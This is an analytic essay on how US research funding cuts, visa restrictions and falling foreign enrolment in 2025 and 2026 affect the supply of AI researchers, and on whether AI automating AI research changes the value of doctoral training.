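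The effect on patenting also depends on the level of training. Most H-1B workers have a bachelor's or master's degree and do ordinary software work that seldom produces patents. The finding that an extra H-1B visa leaves patenting unchanged is therefore weak evidence about people who have spent six years on research. Hunt and Gauthier-Loiselle found larger effects on patenting for immigrants with postgraduate degrees than for other graduates.

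The biggest difference is whether the number of jobs can grow. Mathematicians in the early 1990s competed for a nearly fixed number of university jobs and journal pages, so those that went to the Soviets were unavailable to others. The German chemists arrived in a country whose chemical industry was expanding, and they brought knowledge that others could build on. AI companies are much more like the chemical industry, because they have been hiring as fast as they can find people and an extra researcher with a good idea makes the others more productive.

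The National Academies found that doctoral programmes in computing have plenty of qualified applicants and would take more if they had the money and the professors. A foreign student may therefore take a place that an American wanted. At 63 departments that the Computing Research Association has followed, applications from Americans rose by 44% between 2022 and 2025, to 6,419, while foreign applications rose twice as fast, to 29,071. Departments made offers on roughly 16% of American applications in 2025 and 12% of foreign ones, so they do not appear to prefer foreigners.

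If foreign students stopped coming, departments could fill many of the places with Americans they now reject. Departments judge these applicants to be weaker on average, but the difference may be small, since many probably fall just below the cutoff. This is the strongest argument for the restrictions, but it depends on departments keeping the research money that pays for the places.

### Foreign tuition as research money

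Doctoral students in computing rarely pay fees, because grants and teaching jobs cover them. Foreign undergraduates and master's students usually pay in full, and universities have come to rely on their fees as states have cut funding. John Bound, Breno Braga, Gaurav Khanna and Sarah Turner studied public universities between 1996 and 2012, when state budgets rose and fell with the economy. A 10% cut in state funding led public research universities to enrol about 12% more foreign undergraduates, and the best-funded ones increased foreign enrolment even more. Less famous universities could not attract enough foreign students to do the same, and had to charge local students more or spend less.

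The money can support doctoral research indirectly. Suppose a computing department has 200 foreign master's students and clears $13,700 a year on each, the figure cited by Shen of the US Chamber of Commerce. The surplus would be about $2.7 million a year, enough to pay for about 30 doctoral students if each costs about $90,000 a year in stipend, tuition and insurance. Universities do not have to spend it that way, and many use it for teaching or buildings.

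Kevin Shih examined the rise and fall in foreign graduate enrolment between 1995 and 2005 and estimated that ten more foreign students led universities to enrol about eight more Americans, partly because foreign students' fees paid for the extra places. Borjas found the opposite at elite universities. Both can be right if foreign students who pay fees bring in money for others, while those on scholarships compete for it. A restriction that mainly reduces master's enrolment, such as the proposed OPT fee, would then hurt American students more than one that reduces doctoral enrolment.

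### What happens to 100 doctoral students

To see how much a fall in the stay rate would matter for AI, imagine 100 foreign students starting computing doctorates at American universities. The Council of Graduate Schools found that about two-thirds of international doctoral students who began in the 1990s finished within ten years, and that computing students finished less often than most. If 60 of the 100 finish, 45 would still be in the country five years later at the latest five-year stay rate of 75%. About 28% of computing doctorates specialise in AI or machine learning, according to Inside Higher Ed's report on an earlier edition of the Computing Research Association's survey, so 12.6 of those 45 would be AI specialists.

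| Assumption | AI specialists still in the country, per 100 original places | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 60% finish, 75% stay | 12.6 | |
| Stay rate falls to 65% | 10.9 | −13% |
| 20% fewer students start | 10.1 | −20% |
| Both | 8.7 | −31% |

The ten-point fall in the stay rate, from 75% to 65%, means 1.7 fewer specialists per 100 places, a 13% loss. The share of students who specialise in AI changes the number lost but not the percentage. If half of today's students specialise in AI, which is quite possible given how the field has grown, the same fall means three fewer specialists per 100 places.

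American universities awarded about 3,900 doctorates in computing, broadly defined, in 2023. If 58% went to foreigners, the United States would keep about 475 foreign AI specialists a year at the higher stay rate and about 410 at the lower one, along with about 460 Americans. At the lower rate, the country would lose about 65 people a year, or 7% of the new AI doctorates it would otherwise keep. After ten years the loss would be about 650, compared with the 42,000 American AI researchers whom Akcigit and colleagues followed over two decades.

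By this count, a ten-point fall in the stay rate would do gradual rather than sudden harm. It would also be large by past standards. By Kahn and MacGarvie's estimate, the wait for a green card would have to grow by about four years to cause a fall that large among Chinese graduates. But an average is a poor guide to the best few, who have the most offers from other countries and can leave most easily. Shvadron and colleagues found that, in the past, graduates who stayed were slightly more productive than those who left, so the typical leaver has not been a top performer. That could change as Chinese companies offer more interesting work.

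A fall in the stay rate would affect companies much sooner than a fall in the number of new students. Graduates who leave are missing from American laboratories and companies within months. Enrolling fewer new students would reduce research in university laboratories straight away, but companies would not have fewer graduates to hire until years later. The median computing doctorate completed in 2023 took seven years from the start of graduate school, so most of the people whom American AI companies will recruit from universities before 2030 have already enrolled.

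## What the cuts and restrictions of 2025 and 2026 have done so far

Most effects of the policies of 2025 and 2026 will take years to reach AI companies, but some have already reached universities. People often exaggerate the cuts by quoting budget requests that Congress rejected. But the amounts Congress approved understate the cuts, because NSF did not commit all of that money to research.

### Requested, approved and committed

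After Congress appropriates money, NSF commits it by signing grants, which universities draw on over several years. The requests and appropriations below come from NSF's tables. The commitments come from *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026), which uses a count by Grant Witness, a non-profit that tracks federal research grants.

| Fiscal year | President's request ($ billion) | Appropriation ($ billion) | Committed by NSF ($ billion) |
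|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| 2026 | 3.9 | 8.75 | 6.3 by 17 September |
| 2027 | 4.0 | Undecided | |

President Biden made the 2025 budget request. Congress gave NSF almost as much for 2026 as for 2025, but the agency committed about 22% less. The 2026 figure leaves out the last two weeks of the fiscal year, but contacts inside NSF had told Scott Delaney, a co-founder of Grant Witness, that the agency had effectively finished making grants. NIH was on course to commit as much as it had the year before.

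Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026 without a budget, so NSF has been running on a stopgap law that continues the previous year's rate of spending. House appropriators want to cut the agency by 20%, to about $7.0 billion. Senate appropriators published a draft on 12 November that would give it a modest increase (McKenzie 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). The draft is a working text for the Senate Appropriations Committee, which has not voted on it.

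The stopgap runs out on 11 December. Three days before that, the House Appropriations Committee announced a replacement in *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026). It would give full-year budgets only to Congress itself, military construction and veterans, and keep NSF and most other agencies at current rates until 19 March 2027, nearly halfway through the fiscal year. Smith (2026) reported in *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027* that the House could vote the next day, but that the Senate wanted a much larger bill. Democrats take control of the House on 3 January, so a new Congress will probably settle NSF's budget. Until then the agency won't know whether it will have $7 billion or almost $9 billion, which gives it a reason to commit money slowly.

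### The withheld $1.4 billion

NSF withheld $1.4 billion that Congress meant for research, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report of 2 October 2026 quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). In August, *Nature* had put the sum at $1 billion. NSF had moved the money to a central account that its ordinary programmes could not use, according to *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese summary of the *Nature* report. A staff member said that most of it was for a programme of "major research challenges" in fields such as advanced materials and AI. The two reports probably describe largely the same money.

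Some NSF staff suspected that the withheld money would go to X-Labs, a $1.5 billion programme in the technology directorate. X-Labs pays teams $10 million to $50 million a year under contracts with milestones, according to Widder. The 2026 budget contained no money for X-Labs (Eos, 2026). In August NSF invited applications for more than $1.5 billion of foundational research, but it has not explained where the withheld money went.

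In the report accompanying the 2026 spending law, Congress told NSF not to cut any directorate by more than 5% from its 2024 level. All six older research directorates, including computing, still lost more than 5%, and biology lost 27%. Instructions in such reports usually carry less legal force than the law itself, so Congress's main remedy is to write a stricter law.

The withheld money may still reach researchers, because NSF has two years to commit each appropriation and can use the 2026 money until September 2027. It normally commits everything in the first year, according to Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* (2026). At the 171% return on research that Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated, losing $1.4 billion of research for good would cost the country about $10 billion in today's value, compared with about $0.7 billion if the same research were done a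 year late.

If the money goes to X-Labs instead, any loss depends on whether those teams achieve as much as ordinary grant holders would have. The switch could even help AI in the short run, since it would move some money to AI from fields such as geoscience.

### Why grants fell faster than money

NSF made about 11,380 awards a year in fiscal 2021 to 2024 and about 8,650 in 2025, the fewest since 1985 (Agarwal 2026, *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery*). By mid-September 2026 it had made about 6,200 that year, about 46% below the 2021 to 2024 average, while funding fell by much less.

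A change in how NSF pays for grants explains part of the difference. The agency used to pay many grants in yearly instalments, but now it usually commits the whole sum at the start. Suppose it has $300 million a year and each grant costs $1 million a year for three years. With instalments, it starts 100 grants a year and supports 300 laboratories at any time. If it begins paying new grants in full, it still owes $200 million in instalments on old ones, so it can start only 33 in the first year.

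| Year | New grants | Laboratories with a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 300 |
| 1 | 33 | 233 |
| 2 | 67 | 200 |
| 3 | 100 | 200 |
| 4 | 100 | 267 |
| 5 | 100 | 300 |

The change makes no difference in the long run, but a third of the laboratories go without grants for two years. More go without if the agency also pays off its old grants early, as *Nature* reported NSF has done. Researchers gain some protection, because a later budget cut can't take instalments NSF has already committed.

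The same thing happened with graduate fellowships. Grant Witness (2026) calculated that NSF committed about $110,000 for each new fellow from 2022 to 2024 and $258,000 in 2025. NSF committed a record $387 million to new fellowships in 2025 but chose only 1,500 fellows, down from more than 2,000.

An NSF spokesperson gave Physics Today two other explanations, that the government shutdown of autumn 2025 had delayed awards and that the agency prefers longer and larger grants. NSF's plans for 2027 imply a typical research grant about a fifth larger than in 2025, which would mean about 17% fewer grants from the same budget. The shutdown can explain a slow start, but not why $1.4 billion remained unspent at the end.

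The reductions also varied by field. By September, astronomers had received fewer than half as many grants as usual, while physics grants were down only about 10%. Zhang (2026), in *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*, found that physics had lost less than the other physical sciences.

### Cancelled grants and the overhead cap

NSF also cancelled grants it had already made. Scientific American reported that it ended roughly 1,040 of them, worth $739 million, within two weeks in spring 2025. By 21 May the total had passed 1,600 grants worth about $1.5 billion, according to EHN's *NSF grant funding falls by half as Trump administration slashes science budgets*, which summarises a New York Times count. That was probably about one in 20 of NSF's active grants. The dollar figures probably include money that universities had already spent, in which case they overstate the loss to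 researchers.

Most of the cancelled grants were for science education and diversity programmes. In computing, the agency mainly cancelled grants for research on online misinformation and for efforts to bring under-represented groups into the field, so the direct effect on research into AI methods was small.

Lawsuits recovered some of the money. In August 2025 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ordered NSF to restore about 300 suspended grants at the University of California, Los Angeles, including support for the mathematician Terence Tao. The Supreme Court made such cases harder the same month. In a dispute over NIH grants, five of the nine justices decided provisionally that researchers must usually take claims for cancelled money to a specialised court. That court can award compensation but can't normally order an agency to reinstate a grant.

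Universities have done better in the cases over indirect costs. Judge Angel Kelley in Boston stopped NIH's 15% cap within days of its announcement in February 2025, and an appeals court upheld her ruling in January 2026. The cap was hard to defend because Congress's spending laws had barred NIH from departing from negotiated indirect cost rates since 2018. NSF's version would have mattered most to computer scientists, and Judge Indira Talwani struck it down in June 2025. Other judges in the same court struck down the energy and defence departments' versions.

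The cap has therefore cost universities very little money directly, but several froze hiring or admitted fewer doctoral students in early 2025 in case they lost in court.

The White House has since proposed a broader rule on how agencies award grants, which critics say would let political appointees override scientific merit. The current stopgap law bars the administration from applying that rule, and the House's replacement bill would extend the ban to 19 March.

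### Computer science and doctoral places

By 5 July 2026, NSF's computing directorate had made 474 awards, against an average of 838 by that date in 2021 to 2024.

| Part of NSF | Awards by 5 July 2026 | Average for 2021–24 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | 2,179 | 5,865 | −63% |
| Computing | 474 | 838 | −43% |
| Mathematics and physical sciences | 550 | 1,350 | −59% |
| Social and behavioural sciences | 38 | 357 | −89% |
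| Science education | 45 | 500 | −91% |

Computing lost less than the other fields in the table. After 5 July, the agency made nearly two-thirds of its awards for the year, and its overall shortfall narrowed from 63% to about 46%. Computing's full-year shortfall is therefore probably also smaller than 43%. The energy department also funds computing research, and Congress raised its advanced scientific computing budget by 7.7% for 2026, according to Physics Today.

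Delays cause trouble even when the grants eventually arrive. One university told AAU, Agarwal's organisation, that it now waits an average of 395 days on its successful NSF proposals. Universities usually lend researchers money to cover such gaps, but many AAU members said these funds were running out.

Doctoral admissions have fallen as a result. Departments at 55 AAU universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students for autumn 2026 than a year earlier, after a substantial reduction the year before, according to *Scientists Scramble for Private Cash in Response to Fresh Funding Turbulence* (Deng, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report. The figure covers all subjects, and computing may have done better because its grants fell less and its professors can ask more companies for money.

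Peter Stone, who heads the computing school at the University of Texas at Austin, has approached Lockheed Martin, Honda and several foundations for funding, and his work benefits from the Genesis Mission. His case fits the earlier finding that other funders replace part of lost federal money at well-known universities, but it is weak evidence about less famous departments.

NSF's graduate fellowships rose to a record 2,599 in 2026, even as its research grants fell. In 2025 the agency had planned 2,300 fellowships but at first chose only 1,000 people, then added 500 two months later, according to AIP, which publishes science policy news. Only American citizens and permanent residents can hold these fellowships, whereas professors can use research grants to pay students of any nationality. The change therefore shifts support towards American students. That suits the administration's aims, but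 fellowships don't replace the grants, which also pay for equipment, postdoctoral researchers and computing.

### Foreign students

The most complete figures on foreign students come from Open Doors, an annual count by the Institute of International Education. *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (Childs, 2026) gives the results for 2025/26, the first academic year to begin under the second Trump administration. *International Student Enrollment Down 9% in Fall 2026* (Alonso, 2026) reports the institute's preliminary survey of about 800 universities for autumn 2026.

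| Change from the year before | 2025/26 | Autumn 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| All foreign students, including OPT | −3% | −9% |
| New students | −18% | −15% |
| Undergraduates | −0.3% | −3% |
| Graduate students | −13% | −15% |
| Master's students | −22% | |
| Doctoral students | +3% | |
| Graduates working on OPT | +14% | −6% |

The survey covers only some universities, but the previous one estimated a 17% fall in new foreign students in autumn 2025, close to the 18% in the later full count. If the latest survey is as accurate, about 194,000 new foreign students arrived in 2026/27, 30% fewer than the 277,118 in 2024/25 (Nair, 2026, *11 charts that explain the latest US international student data*).

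The Open Doors total of foreign students for 2025/26 fell by only 3% because it includes graduates on OPT. There were 335,785 of these graduates, mostly people who had arrived in the large intakes of earlier years. The number of foreigners who were studying fell by about 8%.

Totals also change slowly because students stay for years. If a two-year master's programme that usually admits 100 students a year admits 85 one autumn, its total falls by 7.5%, from 200 to 185. The same reduction in a six-year doctoral programme with the same usual intake lowers the total by only 2.5%, from 600 to 585. The total can rise if students put off graduating because jobs are scarce. A 3% rise in foreign doctoral students is therefore compatible with a fall in new ones.

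### Why the doctoral figure matters most for AI

A 22% fall in master's students alongside a small rise in doctoral students is bad for university budgets but has so far had little effect on the supply of AI researchers. Most master's graduates in computing become software engineers, and universities rely on master's students mainly for fees. Doctoral students do much of the research in university laboratories, and AI companies later hire many of their researchers from this group.

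Master's programmes usually take qualified applicants who can pay, so their enrolment depends on how many people want to come and can get a visa. Doctoral enrolment depends much more on grants and teaching jobs. Computing departments offered places to about 12% of foreign doctoral applicants in 2025. If a third of those applicants stopped applying, the departments could still make the same number of offers by accepting 18% of the rest.

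The visa restrictions would then lower the quality of doctoral students before reducing their number, and enrolment figures don't measure quality. The exception is when an admitted student can't get a visa in time, because that place often stays empty until the next year. Research cuts would reduce the number of students directly.

### Have AI researchers stopped moving to the United States?

According to Stanford's AI Index, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States was 89% below its 2017 level and 80% below the previous year's, a much larger fall than in any of the student figures. Together, the two percentages imply a strange pattern in which the number fell by about 8% a year for seven years and then by 80% in one. For every 100 who moved in 2017, 55 moved in the year before the latest and 11 in the latest.

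The earlier decline is believable because it fits the falling share of leading conference authors who work in the United States. The sudden collapse is harder to accept, because no other measure fell nearly as far over a whole year. The $100,000 H-1B fee cut first-time petitions for workers abroad by more than 90%, but it began only in late September 2025. Even if every researcher had needed such a petition, a 90% fall in the last quarter would have lowered the year's total by less than 25%.

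A delay in the data is a more likely explanation. The index tracks authors and inventors, so it usually shows a move only when someone publishes from a new address. A researcher who joined a Boston laboratory in September 2025 might not publish from there until well into 2026, and American patent applications normally stay secret for 18 months. The index came out in spring 2026. If only a quarter of the latest year's moves had shown up when Stanford counted, a true fall of 20% would have looked like a fall of 80%.

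Stanford could test whether the collapse was mostly an effect of the delay by recounting the same year in its 2027 edition. A substantial rise in the number of moves would mean that it was. Comparing countries would also help, because a delay would make arrivals appear to drop everywhere, including in countries that were recruiting hard.

The index and the student figures also cover different people. Someone who comes from Beijing or Mumbai for a doctorate and publishes a first paper in the United States may never appear in the index as having moved. This is one way the index could show falling arrivals while the number of Chinese-educated conference authors working in the United States nearly tripled between 2019 and 2025. The index is better at tracking established researchers, such as professors and experienced engineers. For them, a steady decline since 2017 is likely, but the size of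 the latest drop is unknown.

### How much the new policies explain

New foreign enrolment was falling before President Trump returned to office. It fell by 7% in autumn 2024, mainly because fewer Indian graduate students came after a post-pandemic boom. If it had kept falling by 7% a year, about 240,000 new students would have arrived in autumn 2026, instead of roughly 194,000. On that crude assumption, the earlier trend doesn't explain a little over half of the drop since 2024/25. Because the trend is based on a single year, that share could easily be a third or three-quarters.

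Universities in the autumn 2026 survey mostly blamed the government. They cited visa application problems (88%), travel restrictions (70%), students choosing other countries (60%) and costs (45%). Each could give several reasons, so the percentages don't show how much each one mattered. University staff answered the survey, and they hear more from applicants with visa trouble than from people who never applied.

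Competition from other countries alone can't explain much of the sudden fall, because Canada and Britain, two of the main alternatives, also became less welcoming in the same period. Costs rose gradually and would not explain why nine of the 25 largest source countries, including Vietnam, Pakistan and Italy, sent record numbers of students in 2025/26.

Indian students accounted for nearly all of the fall in foreign graduate students. Their number fell by 34%, or about 60,000. The number of Chinese graduate students fell by only 5%, although the administration's security warnings were mostly about China. Many Indian master's students borrow to study and count on several years of American pay to repay the loan, so they are unusually sensitive to the rules on OPT and H-1B visas and to the job market for new programmers.

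The job market for recent computer science graduates has been weak. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported in 2025 that their unemployment rate was 6.1%, about twice the rate for art history graduates. A weak job market and harsher visa rules both lower the expected return on an American master's degree, and their effects can't be separated in the enrolment data. The State Department also paused new student visa interviews for about three weeks in May and June 2025, just before the busiest season. The pause probably hurt Indian applicants more than those from most countries, because they already faced long waits for interviews.

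Unlike master's students, doctoral students rarely pay fees, and AI companies were competing for people with their skills while entry-level programmers struggled to find work. This helps explain why doctoral numbers held up in a year when master's numbers fell by a fifth. It also suggests that a recovery in hiring would do more to bring back master's students than to bring in future AI researchers.

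Processing delays explain the fall in OPT in autumn 2026. The government stopped processing applications for months from students whose countries were under its travel ban, and by early summer the backlog for new graduates was about four months. OPT numbers will fall again even if DHS abandons its $70,000 fee, because Indians made up 54% of people on OPT in 2025/26, and fewer Indian master's students started that year, most of whom will graduate in 2027. Anyone who measures the effect of the fee will have to allow for that.

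## Whether slow investments matter if AI advances quickly

A student who starts a doctorate in autumn 2027 will normally finish in 2032 or 2033. Leading AI models change much faster. Between April 2025 and early March 2026, eight models took the top place on Epoch AI's index of combined benchmark scores, about one every six weeks. At that rate, more than 40 models would take the lead during one doctorate. A government that pays for the doctorate has to guess what AI will be able to do when the student graduates.

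| Decision in January 2027 | Typical delay | Main effect from about |
|---|---|---|
| Let graduates already in the country keep working | Months | 2027 |
| Build a data centre where power is available | About two years, sometimes much less | 2029 |
| Build a chip factory | Three to five years | 2030–32 |
| Build a transmission line | Four to eight years, often more across several US states | 2031 or later |
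| Connect a large site to a crowded grid | Five to ten years | 2032–37 |
| Pay for a new doctoral place | Five or six years | 2032–33 |
| Pay for more undergraduate places, to get more researchers | About ten years | 2037 |
| Pay for basic research, to raise national productivity | Eight to 15 years | 2035–42 |

Most of these delays apply to building capacity, which can be lost faster than it is built. The table also counts the benefit of a doctoral place only from graduation, although students do research long before that. Tri Dao, for example, was still a doctoral student at Stanford when he led the work on FlashAttention.

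### If AI soon does most AI research

Some people expect AI to do most AI research within a few years. If they are right, a country's position will depend on the chips, power and researchers it has by then. Students who graduate later would add little, so cuts to training would hardly matter. Others see AI research tools as an ordinary extension of existing software, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop.

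The best evidence for the faster view comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Their estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how they analysed the benchmarks.

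In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress may require a roughly tenfold gain in researchers' productivity. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She reasons that models improve through more training compute and better methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding methods also takes compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the labour needed rises by the square of the speed-up, to four to nine times as much. Cotra rounds this up to ten because researchers use up the easiest ideas first.

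Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain from AI at about 12 times, but people are poor judges of such gains. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. Cotra's figure also depends on weighting labour and experiments equally. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, making methods improve 2.5 times as fast would take about four times the labour, not six.

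Her model also implies that faster AI does not make researchers less important as long as they still direct the work. If the number of researchers falls by 7%, methods improve about 3.6% more slowly, whether AI makes each person twice or ten times as productive. The loss disappears only when AI can do the research without them.

### What the companies' own figures show

Google DeepMind found much less acceleration. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concluded that AI had automated parts of its research but had not significantly sped up the whole. The share of code changes written mostly by AI rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

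Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief, nevertheless said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building newer AI systems was a major factor in recent gains. Both could be true if ideas are getting harder to find and AI's help is keeping progress at its old rate. The October finding deserves more weight because it came from a systematic assessment.

OpenAI's figures show the sharpest change. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) recorded how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training, using log-perplexity, where a lower score means better prediction. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

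However, the old rate was unusually slow. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that the record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress between them came mostly from later stages of training. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. That would bend the curve just as suddenly without any help from AI. OpenAI also tested the models on a small amount of text from its own codebase, so some of the jump could be a measurement artefact.

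Anthropic's acceleration has a similar rival explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began using large-scale reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025, so it may have got the same gain a year later. METR's estimate partly fits this idea, because it falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models.

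According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Pretraining figures won't settle the matter either, because they leave out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) stressed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when he released Anthropic's own curve on 4 December. AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, but none of these companies has shown that it can do without its researchers.

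### What would still need people

Automating most of a job makes the rest of it more important. If AI did 80% of research work instantly and people took as long as before on the other 20%, research would go at most five times as fast, and any further gain would have to come from the part people do. That part probably includes choosing problems, noticing wrong results and having ideas unlike anything in the training data. But it may shrink quickly, and METR's staff found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

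Physical experiments are harder to speed up, because cells have to grow and materials have to wear out. If AI automates work at a computer first, a doctorate in biology or engineering will keep its value longer than one in machine learning. Someone who expects rapid automation therefore has a reason to accept NSF's proposed cuts to computing, but not its deeper proposed cuts to biology and engineering.

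Using AI across an economy also takes longer than inventing it. Electric power stations opened in the 1880s, but the economist Paul David showed in 1990 that they did little for American factories' productivity until the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt the factories around small motors. Hospitals and manufacturers may have to reorganise in a similar way. Unlike electric motors, AI can help with its own adoption, so the process should take less than 40 years. Slow adoption is a good argument for training engineers, nurses and technicians who can work with AI, and a weaker one for more doctorates in machine learning.

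### How far to trust the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when AI will outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predictions. AI could automate its own research long before then, since a single difficult occupation is enough to delay the date.

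Forecasters have also been too cautious. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public missed by the most. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also cites an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating it by the end of that year.

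Benchmark and revenue forecasts are easier to score than forecasts of changes in the whole economy, so the misses may be less relevant to 2050 than to 2027. They are still a good reason to plan for earlier dates than the median forecast, but not to plan only for 2027, because a trend based on a few months of one company's data may not continue.

### Fewer Americans studying computer science

Young people seem to be making their own forecasts about AI and jobs. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) reports National Student Clearinghouse figures showing that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026 and by 18% over two years. Graduate enrolment fell by 27% over the same two years, partly because fewer foreign master's students came. Most undergraduates are American, so the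 undergraduate decline is mainly domestic.

From about 2028, smaller undergraduate classes will leave universities with fewer American applicants to replace missing foreign doctoral students. Students who began college in 2026 would not finish doctorates until about 2036. The United States could therefore be short of both foreign and American researchers in the mid-2030s, though the shortage won't matter much if AI has automated research by then.

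Students have misjudged demand for programmers before. After the dot-com crash, the number of new computer science majors at American research universities halved between 2000 and 2007, according to the Computing Research Association. Demand then rose sharply. AI may make this time different, but we can't tell from the enrolment figures.

### What a doctoral place is worth

The value of a doctoral place depends heavily on when AI can do research without people. Suppose a student starts in autumn 2027, takes six years, and then has a 30-year career, and the place costs $90,000 a year. Until research is automated, the student's work is worth $60,000 a year to the country, and after graduating they add $200,000 a year more than they would have without the doctorate. At a discount rate of 7% a year, the place costs $460,000 in today's money.

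| AI automates research in | Value if the doctorate is worth nothing afterwards | Value if it still adds $50,000 a year afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $0.17 million | $0.61 million |
| 2037 | $0.79 million | $1.11 million |
| 2050 | $1.70 million | $1.79 million |

If automation comes in 2037 or 2050, the doctoral place is worth more than it costs, even if the doctorate then becomes useless. If automation comes in 2030, the place is a poor investment unless the training keeps some value afterward. About $33,000 a year would be enough to justify the cost.

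The dollar values are guesses, and the calculation leaves out what the student could have produced in another job during those six years. Counting that output at $100,000 a year would raise the cost to $0.97 million, and a place would no longer pay for itself in 2037 without some lasting value. But a foreign student who would otherwise have stayed abroad gives up no American job, so the lower cost is correct for many of the students the new visa rules affect.

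### Policies that make sense whatever the date

Letting trained graduates stay is the clearest case of a policy that matters even if AI advances quickly. On the same assumptions, a new doctoral graduate who starts work in 2027 adds $600,000 by 2030, six times the $100,000 that three years of OPT would cost under the proposed fees. The policy is more urgent if AI advances quickly, because there would be no time to train replacements.

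Continuing to fund students who are already enrolled also makes sense under all three dates. A fourth-year student needs about two more years of support and could join a company or laboratory by 2029. NSF could protect many of these students by committing its existing appropriations on time. Flexible grid connections, which let data centres start sooner if they use less power at peak times, could also help before 2030. New transmission lines would come too late for AI under the earliest date, though they would still have other uses.

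The value of new doctoral places, undergraduate expansion and new research campuses depends much more on when AI automates research. A government can expand doctoral places a year at a time and stop. If AI automated research in 2030 and a doctoral student left then with a master's degree, the country would lose about $84,000 on the place. If it refused to fund the place and automation came in 2050, it would give up about $1.2 million. A government can't limit its losses on a campus in the same way, because most of the money is spent before the first student arrives.
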